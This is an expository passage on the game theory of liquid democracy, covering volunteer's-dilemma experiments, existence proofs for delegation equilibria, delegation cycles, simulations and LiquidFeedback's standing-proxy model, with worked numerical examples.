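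Przepiorka, Bouman and de Kwaadsteniet (2020), in *The emergence of conventions in the repeated volunteer's dilemma*, had groups of three play the game 48 times. If someone volunteered, every member earned 80 cents. Volunteering cost 50 cents, except that in half of the groups one member paid only 30. Where costs were equal, the three members took turns in 34 per cent of rounds, and a single member regularly volunteered alone in 6 per cent. Where one member had a lower cost, all three took turns in 7 per cent of rounds, and the member with the lower cost regularly volunteered alone in 30 per cent. More than half of the rounds in both conditions followed no such pattern, so even practised groups often failed to coordinate. In a second experiment, making one member stand out without lowering that member's cost was not enough to make them the regular volunteer.

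In theory, too, the player with the lowest cost does not always volunteer. In *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma* (Myatt and Wallace, 2008), players repeatedly revise their choices, with occasional errors. In the long run, the work may fall to someone who has a relatively high cost but is more "reliable".

These results apply only partly to delegation, where a voter's accuracy and effort both matter. Hana is the most accurate, Jun has the lowest effort, and Ivo is second in both. Hana and Ivo tie at 0.75 on accuracy minus effort, so that measure does not determine the choice. A group used to giving each job to the person who finds it easiest would choose Jun, but Hana and Ivo would then have a reason to vote directly.

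An outsider's recommendation can replace a natural focal point. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Hana or Ivo should vote, and both have an accuracy of 0.8 and an effort of 0.1. Neither gains by ignoring the result. The payoff of the trustee chosen to vote would fall from 0.7 to 0.5 by delegating, and the other's would fall from 0.8 to 0.7 by voting. Before the toss, each expects a payoff of 0.75, compared with 0.7 in the mixed equilibrium.

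Kurz, Orland and Posadzy (2017), in *Fairness versus efficiency*, tested such recommendations on 216 people who played a two-person volunteer's dilemma with a benefit of 10 and a cost of 5. Without recommendations, exactly one of the two players volunteered in 45 per cent of cases. This rose to 66 per cent when the recommendations split the work equally, and to 62 per cent, not significantly lower, when one player was told to volunteer nine times out of ten. In that unequal arrangement, the favoured players earned an average of 7.0 points per round. The others earned 5.0, the same as if they had always volunteered. People seem willing to accept an unfair arrangement if the alternative is failing to coordinate.

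### Fairness

Whoever votes bears all the effort, but the others do not make her worse off by delegating to her. Hana gets 0.75 from voting whether Ivo and Jun delegate or vote themselves. She could still complain that they benefit from her work and contribute nothing, and in a study group or a shared flat, many people would find that reason enough to object. The delegation game does not include such feelings, and it gives voters no way to compensate the person who votes.

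The sole voter also decides alone. The payoffs don't include any pleasure in this, but a trustee who enjoyed having the final word might be glad to do the reading. Ivo and Jun might then be the ones with a grievance, since they have no influence on the result. As long as all three share a type, this harms Ivo and Jun only when Hana makes a mistake they would have avoided.

Taking turns would be fairer, but it requires more than one decision. Over two similar decisions, two trustees with an accuracy of 0.8 and an effort of 0.1 could each vote once and average a payoff of 0.75. When abilities differ, equal turns reduce the group's combined payoff, which falls by 0.20 across the three trustees every time Ivo votes in Hana's place. When it is Jun's turn, Hana and Ivo would each rather vote than rely on him, so a rota that included him would need some reward or penalty beyond the decision itself.

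The efforts in the game are also a poor guide to who ought to do the work. Because effort is measured in units of accuracy, it depends on how much a person cares about accuracy as well as on how hard she finds the reading. Ivo's effort of 0.05 could mean that he is a property lawyer who can read a lease in twenty minutes. It could also mean that he needs a whole evening, as Hana does, but would feel worse than she would about voting carelessly. Giving the work to the trustee with the lower effort would make sense if Ivo is the lawyer, but it would penalise him if he is only more conscientious.

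## Does a stable pattern of delegation always exist?

The three trustees could always settle on one of them to read the lease, because they had the same interests and each could delegate to either of the other two. In most organisations, people trust only some of their colleagues and do not all want the same thing. If such a group had no pure equilibrium, somebody would always have a reason to change her choice, and we could not use the theory to predict who votes. Nash's theorem does not rule this out, because the equilibrium it guarantees may require voters to randomise. Brill and colleagues note that real platforms typically require definite delegations.

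Bloembergen and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium exists in two cases: when types are fixed, and when voting takes no effort.

### Fixed types

With fixed types, the voters fall into two camps, one for each option. Suppose that everyone's final delegate belongs to her own camp. A voter who delegated into the other camp instead would get at most 0.5, because her payoff would be one minus the accuracy of her new final delegate. She can always get at least that much by voting directly, so we can analyze each camp separately.

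Within a camp, the network may prevent some people from delegating to others. The proof divides the camp into strongly connected components, which are groups, each as large as possible, in which anyone's vote could reach anyone else through a chain of permitted delegations. Links between two components all run in the same direction, because if votes could travel both ways, the two would be one component. The proof can therefore start with the components that have no links out and handle each remaining component after all those it links to.

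In each component, the construction has three steps:

1. Find the voter with the highest accuracy minus effort.
2. Find the highest inherited accuracy that anyone in the component could get from a neighbour outside it. Those neighbours have already made their choices.
3. If the outside offer is higher, everyone in the component sends her vote out through that neighbour. If not, the voter from step 1 votes, and everyone else in the component delegates to her, directly or through a chain.

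Nobody gains by changing her choice. If the component's votes are delegated outside it, each member gets more than any of them could get by voting. If one member votes, no outside offer is better for her, and delegating inside the component would create a cycle. The others inherit her full accuracy, which is at least as high as any outside offer or their own accuracy minus effort.

Suppose five members of a sports club have the same type. Rosa, Sam and Tess know one another. Tess also reads Uma's newsletter and would trust Uma with her vote, but Uma has never heard of Tess. Uma trusts only Vic, who trusts her in return.

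| Member | Component | Accuracy | Effort | Payoff from voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uma | first | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Vic | first | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Rosa | second | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Sam | second | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Tess | second | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Uma and Vic come first. Vic has the higher payoff from voting, so he votes and Uma delegates to him. Tess can now offer her friends an accuracy of 0.80 by delegating to Uma. Among Rosa, Sam and Tess, Rosa has the highest payoff from voting, at 0.78. That is less than 0.80, so all three delegate and their votes go to Vic. Rosa is the best judge in the club, but she gives up 0.10 in accuracy to save 0.12 in effort. If her effort were 0.08, she would vote, and Sam and Tess would get an accuracy of 0.90 through her instead of 0.80 through Vic.

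### No effort

The second theorem allows types to be random, as long as they are independent, but sets everyone's effort to zero. The zero-effort assumption fits a committee whose members have all read the papers before deciding whether to delegate.

Let yᵢ be twice the probability that option 1 is better for voter *i*, minus 1. It is positive if she leans towards option 1 and negative if she leans towards option 0. The edge of the proximity between *i* and *j* is then yᵢyⱼ, so if *j* becomes the final delegate of *i*, the payoff *u* of voter *i* satisfies

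2u − 1 = yᵢ · yⱼ · (2qⱼ − 1)

The last two factors depend only on the delegate. Two voters who lean the same way therefore rank all possible final delegates in the same order, although the one with the weaker lean gains less from a good delegate.

Let everyone start by voting directly, then reconsider one at a time, each changing her choice only if she gains by it. Suppose Ana has delegated to Ben, and Ben now switches to a better final delegate, taking Ana's vote with his. Ana delegated to Ben because this gave her a higher payoff than her own accuracy, and hence more than 0.5, and no earlier change has hurt her. If Ben was delegating too, he and Ana were both getting more than 0.5 from the same final delegate, so they lean the same way and share a ranking. Ben's change is therefore good for Ana too.

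The other possibility is that Ben was voting directly. Ana was then getting more than 0.5 from him, so the two again lean the same way. Voting gave Ben an edge of 2q − 1. A final delegate with Ben's own accuracy and lean would give him *y*² times that edge, which is no larger. Anyone he prefers to voting must therefore rank above him in the order he shares with Ana, so she gains in this case too.

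No change hurts anybody, so each one raises the sum of the payoffs. The group can therefore never return to an earlier delegation profile, and because there are finitely many profiles, the changes must eventually stop at an equilibrium.

Bloembergen and colleagues' published proof contains a mistake at this point. They multiply a delegate's accuracy by his proximity and assume that the delegate who gives the higher payoff also has the higher product. But a delegate with an accuracy of 0.5 and a proximity of 1 gives a payoff of 0.50 and has a product of 0.50, while one with 0.6 for both gives a higher payoff, 0.52, and has a lower product, 0.36. The theorem is still true because the argument from shared rankings does not need this step.

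The argument fails when voting directly takes effort. If Ben delegates to Gus to avoid the reading, the inherited accuracy of a member who relies on Ben and always shares his type falls from 0.80 to 0.66. She might then take back her vote, which might lead others to change their choices, and the proof does not rule out the group returning to its original pattern of delegation.

### Random types with effort

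Bloembergen and colleagues left the general case, with both random types and effort, as their main open question. No later paper seems to have answered it. In their simulations, where everyone had the same type, one-by-one changes always came to an end. If types are independent, as Bloembergen and colleagues assume, a stable pattern always exists. The argument below is not from the literature, but it needs only the formula for *u*.

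Voters who lean towards option 1 and voters who lean towards option 0 again form two camps, and nobody gains by delegating into the other one. A voter with no lean at all gets 0.5 from any delegation and can vote. Every other voter has two numbers:

sᵢ = (2qᵢ − 1) · |yᵢ|

tᵢ = (2qᵢ − 1 − 2eᵢ) / |yᵢ|

Each voter *i* has a worth sᵢ as a final delegate to others in her camp, and a threshold tᵢ that a final delegate's worth must exceed before she would rather delegate than vote. She gains by delegating to the direct voter *j* exactly when sⱼ > tᵢ.

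With fixed types, *t* is never greater than *s*, but with random types it can be, because a voter who votes directly runs no risk that her delegate wants something else. One component may then need several direct voters, and the construction for fixed types no longer works.

The new construction settles the voters' choices gradually. A settled voter has made a choice that will remain her best response whatever the others do later. Her worth to a neighbour is the *s* of her final delegate. An unsettled voter's prospects are all the values she might still get by delegating. They include the *s* of any other unsettled voter who may still vote, and the worth of any settled voter to whom an unsettled voter can delegate.

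1. If a voter's *t* is at least as high as her best prospect, she votes.
2. If her best prospect exceeds her *t* and comes from a settled neighbour, she delegates to that neighbour.
3. If neither rule applies to anyone, take the unsettled voter with the highest *s* among those who may still vote, and call her *a*. First settle all the unsettled voters whose votes cannot reach *a* through other unsettled voters, using the same rules as if they were a separate group. If *a* then has no settled neighbour worth more than tₐ, she votes and everyone who is still unsettled sends her vote to *a*. If she does have such a neighbour, bar *a* from voting and go back to rule 1.

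No later choice can give voters settled by the first two rules anything better. When neither rule applies, sₐ must be higher than the *t* of every other unsettled voter and at least as high as anything else available, so everyone who can reach *a* would like her to vote. Voters who cannot reach *a* have no links to unsettled voters who can, and so have no reason to wait for them. If *a* votes, she has no better option, because her neighbours either pass her vote back to her or offer her no more than tₐ.

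A voter whom rule 3 bars from voting will certainly delegate in the end, because delegating to one of her neighbours is already better for her than voting. She remains unsettled only because delegating to somebody else may lead to a better final delegate. Each round settles or bars at least one voter, so the procedure must end, and it ends in a pure equilibrium.

This example shows how the rules work for five neighbours who can all delegate to one another. For each neighbour, the first column of figures gives the probability that option 1 is better for them.

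| Neighbour | Option 1 better | Accuracy | Effort | *s* | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Olga | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Mona | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.72 | 1.13 |
| Lev | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Nils | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.83 |

Mona's *t* is higher than anyone's *s*, so she votes. Neither of the first two rules then applies to the other four. Kim's best prospect is Olga, and everyone else's is Kim. By rule 3, Kim would vote, but delegating to Mona is worth 0.72 to her, more than her *t* of 0.50, so she will not vote. Without Kim, Nils's best prospect is Olga at 0.80, which is less than his *t*, so he votes. Olga's best remaining prospect is Mona, so she delegates to her, as do Lev and Kim.

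Kim and Olga would be the most valuable delegates, but neither votes. If Kim voted, Nils would prefer to delegate to Kim, for a payoff of 0.77. He gets 0.75 by voting himself and would get only 0.72 by delegating to Mona.

### Voters who want different delegates

Whether an equilibrium exists in these games depends on whether voters in the same camp agree about who is a good delegate. Escoffier and colleagues, who let voters rank their final delegates in any order, give an example with three voters that has no equilibrium. *Pirates in Wonderland* contains a similar example with numerical payoffs. Each row of the table shows one voter's payoff, depending on who casts that voter's ballot.

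| | Rui | Sana | Theo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rui** | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| **Sana** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Theo** | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Anyone whose vote ends in a cycle gets nothing. If two or three of them vote, at least one voter's favourite is also voting, and that voter can gain by delegating to the favourite. If Theo alone votes, Sana is content, but Rui would rather vote because Theo, the one person he does not want, casts his ballot. Likewise, if Rui or Sana votes alone, one of the other two would rather vote. If nobody votes, each of them can gain 0.5 by voting.

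Escoffier and colleagues show exactly which groups can be the direct voters in an equilibrium when everyone can delegate to everyone else and nobody prefers to abstain. No member of the group may prefer delegating to another member over voting directly, and everyone outside the group must prefer delegating to at least one member over voting directly. Graph theorists call such a group a kernel. Deciding whether a kernel exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large electorate. The problem remains NP-complete even if nobody can delegate to more than five others.

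They also find that, if links run both ways and everyone is connected, an equilibrium exists for every possible set of rankings exactly when the network is a tree, meaning that it contains no closed loops. To see why a tree always has an equilibrium, suppose a voter at the tip of a branch, called Lou, has only one neighbour, Pat. If Pat would rather vote than rely on Lou, the other voters can reach an equilibrium without Lou, who then takes the best option left. If Pat would rather rely on Lou, the other voters can reach an equilibrium as if Pat's own ballot were Lou's. If Pat votes in that equilibrium, Pat delegates to Lou instead and Lou votes. Otherwise, Lou again takes the best option left. Repeating this argument removes one voter at a time until one remains. A network with a loop can lack an equilibrium, because the people around the loop can always be given rankings like those of Rui,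 Sana and Theo.

Few workplaces or associations are trees, because two friends of the same person often know each other. But rankings are not arbitrary either. Escoffier, Gilbert and Pass-Lanneau (2018), in *Iterative Delegations in Liquid Democracy with Restricted Preferences*, let everyone delegate to anyone and show that each of three restrictions on the rankings guarantees an equilibrium:

- *Single-peaked rankings.* The voters stand in a line, for instance from left to right, and of two people on the same side of her, each voter prefers the nearer one.
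- *Symmetrical rankings.* Whenever one voter would accept another as her final delegate, the other would accept her.
- *Distance-based rankings.* The voters have positions in a space, and each accepts those who are close to her.

For distance-based rankings, we can construct a kernel by starting with the voter who accepts the smallest range of people. She votes, and everyone who accepts her will delegate. The remaining voters have ranges at least as wide as hers but do not accept her, so they are too far away for her to accept them. We then repeat this with the remaining voters until none are left.

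The same idea shows that the delegation game has an equilibrium whenever everyone can delegate to everyone else, even if types are correlated. Voter *i* gets an edge of (2qⱼ − 1)(2pᵢⱼ − 1) from the final delegate *j*. Multiplying all of her edges by 2qᵢ − 1 does not change which option she prefers, and the result is symmetric in *i* and *j*, like a distance. The voter with the highest value of (2qᵢ − 1)(2qᵢ − 1 − 2eᵢ), the rescaled value of voting directly, now goes first. Voters with an accuracy of exactly 0.5 choose last, because nobody gains by relying on them.

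This rules out a circle like that of Rui, Sana and Theo in a delegation game with three voters who can all delegate to one another. But such a circle can occur in a larger group if types are correlated and the network is incomplete. Suppose the three friends now play the delegation game and voting takes no effort. Each friend has an accuracy of 0.55 and knows one specialist whom the other two do not. The specialists have an accuracy of 1, so a friend's payoff from delegating to a specialist equals the proximity between them.

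| Friend | Own specialist | Rui's specialist | Sana's specialist | Theo's specialist | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rui | 0.65 | – | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Sana | 0.65 | 0.60 | – | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Theo | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.60 | – | 0.55 |

These proximities are possible. The first row holds if a coin toss decides each specialist's type and Rui's type is copied from Sana's specialist with probability 0.5, from his own specialist with probability 0.3 and from Theo's specialist with probability 0.2. The same pattern gives the other two rows.

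The specialists vote, because no other choice would be better for them. The friends never vote, because each would rather delegate to the specialist he or she knows. If at least two friends do this, one of them would rather delegate to the other, whose specialist he or she prefers. If only Theo delegates to his specialist and the others' votes follow his, Rui gets 0.60 and would rather switch back to his own specialist for 0.65. If none of them delegates to a specialist, all three votes are lost in a cycle. So this game has no pure equilibrium, even though voting takes no effort. The second theorem of Bloembergen and colleagues therefore needs the assumption that types are independent.

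This kind of disagreement seems quite likely in practice. Three colleagues may each trust a different expert, agree with the experts to different degrees and be able to reach the other experts only through one another. A platform that let every member delegate directly to any other would remove the problem in this example, if people were willing to trust an expert they did not know personally.

Even if an equilibrium exists, voters may not find it. Escoffier and colleagues describe five voters who can all delegate to one another. Voters 1 and 2 would each rather delegate to the other than vote. Voters 3, 4 and 5 all like voter 1 best, do not accept voter 2, and rank one another in a cycle. The only equilibrium is for voter 1 to vote and everyone else to delegate to her. But if voter 1 has already delegated to voter 2, she has no reason to change her choice, and voters 3, 4 and 5 keep changing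 theirs forever.

### Voters who like power

The equilibria of the delegation game often require good judges to give up their votes, which people who enjoy influence may refuse to do. Zhang and Grossi leave out effort and assume that everyone has the same interests. A voter's payoff is her power, measured as before, multiplied by the accuracy of her final delegate. Delegating can make her ballot more accurate but cannot increase her power.

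An equilibrium provably exists if everyone can delegate to everyone else. The proof starts with everyone voting directly. Voters then decide in turn whether to delegate to the most accurate person in the group, until nobody else wants to. Nobody regrets having delegated, because as more people delegate, the power of those who have already done so does not fall, while the power of the remaining direct voters, except the most accurate one, does. This equilibrium has no long chains, since a voter never loses power by delegating straight to her final delegate instead of through someone else.

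Zhang and Grossi also state that an equilibrium may not exist if the network is incomplete, but the example in their paper does not show this. In it, a proposal needs four of six votes. Voters 1 and 2 can delegate only to voter 3, and voters 4 and 5 only to voter 6. The accuracies of the six are 0.51, 0.7, 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, in that order. If only voter 1 delegates, nobody gains by changing her choice:

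| Voter | Payoff from voting | Payoff from delegating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.169 |
| 2 | 0.175 | 0.169 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.141 |
| 5 | 0.175 | 0.141 |

In their proof, they argue that voter 4 would gain by delegating, because they calculate her power afterwards as 3/16. The correct figure is 5/32, which they use a few steps later in the same proof. It is therefore unclear from this paper whether a desire for power can prevent an equilibrium. Brill and colleagues do have sound examples of another kind, in which no equilibrium exists because voters do not know who will take part.

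### Approximate equilibria

*Pirates in Wonderland* deals with the lack of a pure equilibrium by letting voters randomise. Nash's theorem then guarantees a mixed equilibrium, but it may be a very bad one. Suppose that Rui, Sana and Theo get only 0.1 from voting themselves instead of 0.5, while the other payoffs stay the same. In the only equilibrium, each of them votes with probability 0.1 and otherwise delegates to his or her favourite. Most of the time, all three delegate and their votes are lost. Each has an expected payoff of 0.1, for a total of 0.3. If Rui and Sana voted and Theo delegated to Rui, the total would be 1.2.

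The paper's solution is to accept choices that are nearly best responses. In an ε-equilibrium, every voter gets at least 1 − ε times the most she could get by changing her strategy. For any ε between 0 and 1, some ε-equilibrium has a total payoff of at least ε times the highest possible total. With ε = 1/2, every voter gets at least half of the most she could get by changing her strategy, and the group gets at least half of the highest possible total. No better guarantee of this kind holds for all such games.

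The proof starts with the delegation profile that has the highest total and requires each of its direct voters to vote with a probability of at least ε. Everyone is otherwise free to do what is best for her. A fixed-point theorem similar to the one Nash used shows that there is a combination of strategies in which each voter does as well as she can within these limits. The requirement lowers a direct voter's payoff by at most a share ε of her best payoff, because she can still do what she likes with probability 1 − ε. Each of the other voters can delegate to the person who represents her in the original profile. That person votes with a probability of at least ε, so the voter who delegates gets at least ε times her payoff in that profile. The direct voters get at least what they would get by always voting.

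For the delegation game, the guarantee with ε = 1/2 is almost trivial. Voting directly gives a payoff between 0.5 and 1, and nobody can get more than 1, so if everyone votes, each voter gets at least half of the most she could have, and so does the group. The guarantee is more informative for games in which a bad delegate can leave a voter with nothing. Even there, a voter who could double her payoff by changing her delegate may not keep to such an equilibrium.

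### Split votes and a penalty for long chains

In *Generalizing Liquid Democracy to Multi-Agent Delegation*, Bersetche (2022) lets voters divide their votes instead of randomising. A voter may give 50 per cent of her vote to one person and 30 per cent to another, and cast the remaining 20 per cent herself. If part of a vote comes back to someone who has already passed it on, she divides it again in the same proportions. Each voter cares about how much of her vote each person finally casts and how much of it is lost.

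Dividing votes does not guarantee an equilibrium. Bersetche gives an example with two voters, here called Pia and Quinn. Pia would rather have her vote lost than cast it herself, and would rather cast it herself than have Quinn cast it. Quinn most wants Pia to cast his vote and least wants it to be lost. If Pia votes, Quinn delegates to her. She then delegates to him, and both votes are lost in a cycle. Quinn takes his vote back, but he now casts Pia's too, so she takes hers back and the sequence repeats. It is odd for a voter to want her vote lost, but Bersetche reports that a game with three voters and more ordinary preferences has no equilibrium either.

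Splitting does not help because a tiny change in the split can have a huge effect. If Pia and Quinn each delegate everything to the other, both votes are lost. If Quinn instead keeps 1 per cent of whatever reaches him, the votes go back and forth between them until he has cast both in full. Most proofs that an equilibrium exists use fixed-point theorems that require payoffs to change smoothly, but here the payoffs jump.

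Bersetche removes the jump by making votes lose a small share of their weight at every step. If the share is 2 per cent and Quinn keeps 1 per cent, he casts about a fifth of Pia's vote and the rest disappears. The amount he casts rises smoothly as he keeps more. The game has an equilibrium as long as the share lost at each step is above zero.

The drawback of the penalty is that delegating to someone becomes slightly worse than copying what she does with her own vote, because delegating to her makes the chain one step longer. In ordinary liquid democracy, the two have the same effect. With a penalty of 2 per cent, a vote that passes through three delegations keeps 94 per cent of its weight. The voters who lose most are those like Ana, who know no expert themselves and depend on a friend to find one. Bersetche can make this loss as small as he likes by lowering the penalty, but without any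 penalty an equilibrium is no longer guaranteed.

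## Delegation cycles and what voters know about each other

Most of the equilibria described so far require voters to know where every vote in the network will end up. Bloembergen and colleagues simulated how well a group does when its members know only about their neighbours. Each group had 250 voters of the same type, so anyone who delegated inherited her final delegate's full accuracy. Voters' own accuracy averaged 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Effort was either zero for everyone or varied around an average of 0.025.

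The voters were linked in four kinds of network. In a random network, every pair of voters is equally likely to be linked. In a regular network, everyone has the same number of neighbours. A small-world network has tight clusters with a few shortcuts between them, and a scale-free network has a few hubs with very many links. The average number of neighbours ranged from 4 to 24. Bloembergen and colleagues ran each setting 2,500 times, with 100 draws of accuracy and effort on each of 25 networks.

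### Voters who take turns

In the first set of simulations, everyone starts by voting directly. Voters then reconsider one at a time, each knowing the current accuracy of the ballots cast on her neighbours' behalf, until nobody wants to change. Every run ended, with or without effort. The table gives the results with effort, averaged over the four kinds of network.

| Average number of neighbours | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
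|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of choice before the group settled | 294.7 | 259.4 | 252.9 | 250.9 | 250.2 | 249.9 |
| Highest accuracy in the group | 0.8908 | 0.8908 | 0.8904 | 0.8909 | 0.8904 | 0.8910 |
| Average accuracy at the end | 0.8906 | 0.8903 | 0.8897 | 0.8899 | 0.8890 | 0.8893 |

Each run ends with a single direct voter, so at least 249 of the 250 voters have to change their choice. In well-connected networks, hardly anyone changes twice. The sole voter is the most accurate person in the group when voting takes no effort, and her accuracy is within 1 per cent of the highest when it does. This shortfall grows with the number of neighbours, probably because the best voter is then more likely to know someone almost as accurate and delegate to them.

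The process is slower when voters are further apart in the network. With four neighbours per voter and no effort, it took 318 changes in small-world networks, where two voters were on average 4.97 links apart, and 278 in scale-free networks, where the average was 3.41.

These voters must know more than how accurate their neighbours' ballots are. Suppose Hana and Ivo, the two charity trustees, both have accuracy 0.8 and effort 0.1, and Ivo already delegates to Hana. The ballot cast for him has accuracy 0.8, while Hana gets only 0.7 by voting, once her effort is subtracted. If she compared only these two numbers, she would delegate to him and create a cycle. To avoid this, she has to know that the ballot cast for Ivo is her own. She can check this on a platform that publishes delegations, but not on one that keeps them secret.

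### Voters who choose at the same time

In the second set of simulations, 250 voters choose once, all at the same time. Each knows her neighbours' own accuracies and acts as if all of them were going to vote.

When voting directly took no effort, delegation raised average accuracy in every network, and raised it more when voters had more neighbours. Majority accuracy fell because fewer people voted directly. When voting directly took effort, average accuracy dropped sharply and majority accuracy was lower too. Both got worse as the number of neighbours grew, and up to half of the voters ended up in delegation cycles.

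Even an average effort of 0.025 can do this much damage because it allows delegation cycles to form. Without effort, accuracy rises along every delegation chain, so no cycle is possible. With effort, the best voter in a neighbourhood also delegates if her lead over the second best is smaller than her effort. Suppose her accuracy is 0.85, the second-best voter's is 0.84, and voting takes her an effort of 0.025. She would get 0.825 by voting and expects 0.84 by delegating to him, a gain of 0.015. But if he knows nobody better than her, he delegates to her at the same time. This creates a cycle, and her payoff falls to 0.5, which is 0.325 less than she would have got by voting. Everyone who delegated to either of them, directly or through others, also loses their vote.

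Leaving ties aside, all the cycles in these simulations must be pairs of this kind. A voter who delegates chooses her most accurate neighbour. Links run in both directions, so she is also her proxy's neighbour, and anyone the proxy chooses is at least as accurate as she is. Accuracy therefore never falls over two steps of a chain. It cannot keep rising around a cycle either, so two steps must lead back to the same person.

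This also suggests why more connections make things worse. A voter who is more accurate than all four of her neighbours leads the best of them by 0.033 on average, which is more than the average effort. With 24 neighbours, the average lead is only 0.022. A dense network also has fewer such voters, so each of them takes more votes with her into a cycle.

Scale-free networks had the lowest majority accuracy. They ended up with more direct voters than the other networks, but those voters were less accurate and the delegation chains were longer. Bloembergen and colleagues contrast them with small-world networks, where they say short distances bring voters close to their best delegate. This explanation is doubtful because, at four neighbours per voter, they measured the longest distances in small-world networks and the shortest in scale-free ones.

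The voters in these simulations also naively expect their neighbours to vote, although the neighbours have the same reason to delegate. Under this rule, Hana and Ivo would delegate to each other every time, rather than one time in nine as in the mixed equilibrium. The simulations therefore exaggerate the harm for people who have learned to expect others to delegate, but they may be fairly accurate for a group's first vote on a new platform.

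### Ways to remove cycles

*Binary Voting with Delegable Proxy* (Christoff and Grossi, 2017) was among the first papers to analyse liquid democracy as a voting rule. It examined delegation cycles and a second problem, that delegating on several logically connected issues can leave a voter with contradictory positions. Researchers have since proposed many remedies for cycles. A survey by Grossi and colleagues separates models that tolerate cycles from those that remove them or prevent them from forming.

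One way to prevent cycles is to let voters delegate only to people more competent than themselves. This would have worked in the simulations, but somebody would have to measure competence, and Hana could no longer save effort by relying on a slightly worse judge. Other models give each voter a fallback vote that counts if her delegation ends in a cycle, or have a central authority choose among the delegations voters are willing to make.

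Voters could also rank several proxies, so that a vote goes to the second choice when the first leads into a cycle. In *Circular Delegations*, Behrens (2015) reports from work with Björn Swierczek that every such system has one of two faults if it meets a few basic requirements, including that voters get the delegates they choose in simple cases. Either it treats people who delegate differently from people who vote directly, or it allows "negative voting weight", where support for an option can count against it.

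*As Time Goes By* (Markakis and Papasotiropoulos, 2023) uses the time before the deadline, when voters may still change their minds about voting or delegating. These changes create more ways for a delegated vote to reach someone who votes, so it is less likely to get stuck in a cycle or with someone who abstains.

### Delegations that stay in place

The developers of LiquidFeedback think that most of these remedies solve a problem their users do not have. In *The Temporal Dimension in the Analysis of Liquid Democracy Delegation Graphs*, Behrens, Kistner and colleagues (2022) object to the assumption that people choose between delegating and voting. On their platform these are separate decisions, with four possible combinations:

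| | Has a delegation | Has no delegation |
|---|---|---|
| **Votes** | her own ballot counts | her own ballot counts |
| **Does not vote** | her proxy's choice counts | she abstains |

A member can name one proxy for all issues, a different one for a subject area and another for a single issue, and the most specific delegation applies. Grossi and Nitsche point out that members made many of these delegations before the issues in question came up, and that a member who names no proxy has not committed to voting.

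Behrens and colleagues give an example in which Daisy delegates to Ernie, Ernie and Alice delegate to Bob, and Bob delegates to Chris. Chris seems to hold five votes. If Bob votes directly, he casts four of them and Chris casts only his own.

Grossi and Nitsche calculate how this affects long chains. If everyone votes with probability one half, a vote that starts *d* steps away reaches a given person with probability 0.5 to the power *d*. If 10,000 people delegate directly to someone, she can therefore expect to cast 5,001 votes when she votes, but only about two if the 10,000 delegations form a single chain that ends with her.

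A cycle is also less harmful on such a platform, as in the earlier example of three friends who each vote on a random half of the issues. Behrens and colleagues call the loop a "compound endpoint", because whichever member votes first receives all the votes that reach the loop. If a second member votes, she takes back her own vote and those that reach her before they reach the first voter. Some active users create such loops on purpose, in case they forget to vote. Behrens and colleagues also oppose automatic rescue of unused votes. They expect people to notice that a proxy is inactive and replace her, and a rescue might keep them from noticing.

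This answer works well for active groups whose members miss different issues, but less well for other groups. If five people in a loop each vote on a tenth of the issues, they still lose their votes 59 per cent of the time. If the three friends all skip the same half of the issues, they lose their votes half the time instead of one time in eight. Grossi and Nitsche maintain that cycles never reduce the number of votes cast. That is true if the last person in the chain would otherwise have delegated to nobody, but she might have delegated to an outsider who always votes.

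### A game with uncertain turnout

Brill and colleagues turned the developers' account into a game, the default delegation model. Each voter names a standing proxy, or nobody, before she knows who will take part. Voter *i* has three fixed characteristics:

- a position xᵢ between 0 and 1, for instance from left to right
- a probability vᵢ of voting on any given issue, independently of the others
- a tolerance τᵢ, the greatest distance at which she would still rather have someone vote for her than lose her vote.

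Voter *i*'s payoff is τᵢ − *d*, where *d* is her distance from the person who casts her ballot. It equals τᵢ when she votes herself and is negative when the final delegate is outside her tolerance. If her vote is lost, she gets zero.

To find her expected payoff, follow the delegations from *i* until they stop or return to someone already on the list. Call these people y₀, y₁, y₂ and so on, where y₀ is *i* herself. The first of them who votes casts her ballot, so

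uᵢ = Σₖ (τᵢ − distance from i to yₖ) · v(yₖ) · (1 − v(y₀)) · … · (1 − v(yₖ₋₁))

Each term is the payoff from having yₖ as the final delegate, multiplied by the probability that yₖ votes and nobody earlier on the list does.

Brill and colleagues illustrate the model with six voters, who all have a tolerance of 0.25.

| Voter | Position | Probability of voting | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | B |
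| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | C |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | A |
| D | 0.5 | 0.3 | E |
| E | 0.6 | 0.1 | D |
| F | 0.8 | 0.3 | nobody |

Suppose that only A and F vote. A then casts three votes, F casts one, and the votes of D and E are lost. To see why D nevertheless relies on E, compare the options D has while the others keep their proxies:

| D's proxy | Who may vote for D, in order | D's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
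| E | E | 0.0855 |
| B | B, C, A | 0.0845 |
| C | C, A, B | 0.0753 |
| nobody | – | 0.0750 |
| F | F | 0.0645 |
| A | A, B, C | 0.0520 |

D votes 30 per cent of the time, which is worth 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. Naming E adds 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.0105, for the cases in which D stays away and E votes. C is just as close to D as E is and votes twice as often, but naming C adds almost nothing. C usually passes the vote to A, who votes 80 per cent of the time and is outside D's tolerance. (The published table has the payoffs for E and B the wrong way round.)

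None of the other five can gain by changing proxy either, so these delegations are an equilibrium. The loop of A, B and C fails only when all three stay away, which happens 11 per cent of the time. The loop of D and E fails 63 per cent of the time, but both still benefit from it, since D alone would miss 70 per cent of the votes and E 90 per cent. The same six voters have a second equilibrium, in which they form two groups instead of three.

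### When no choice of proxies is stable

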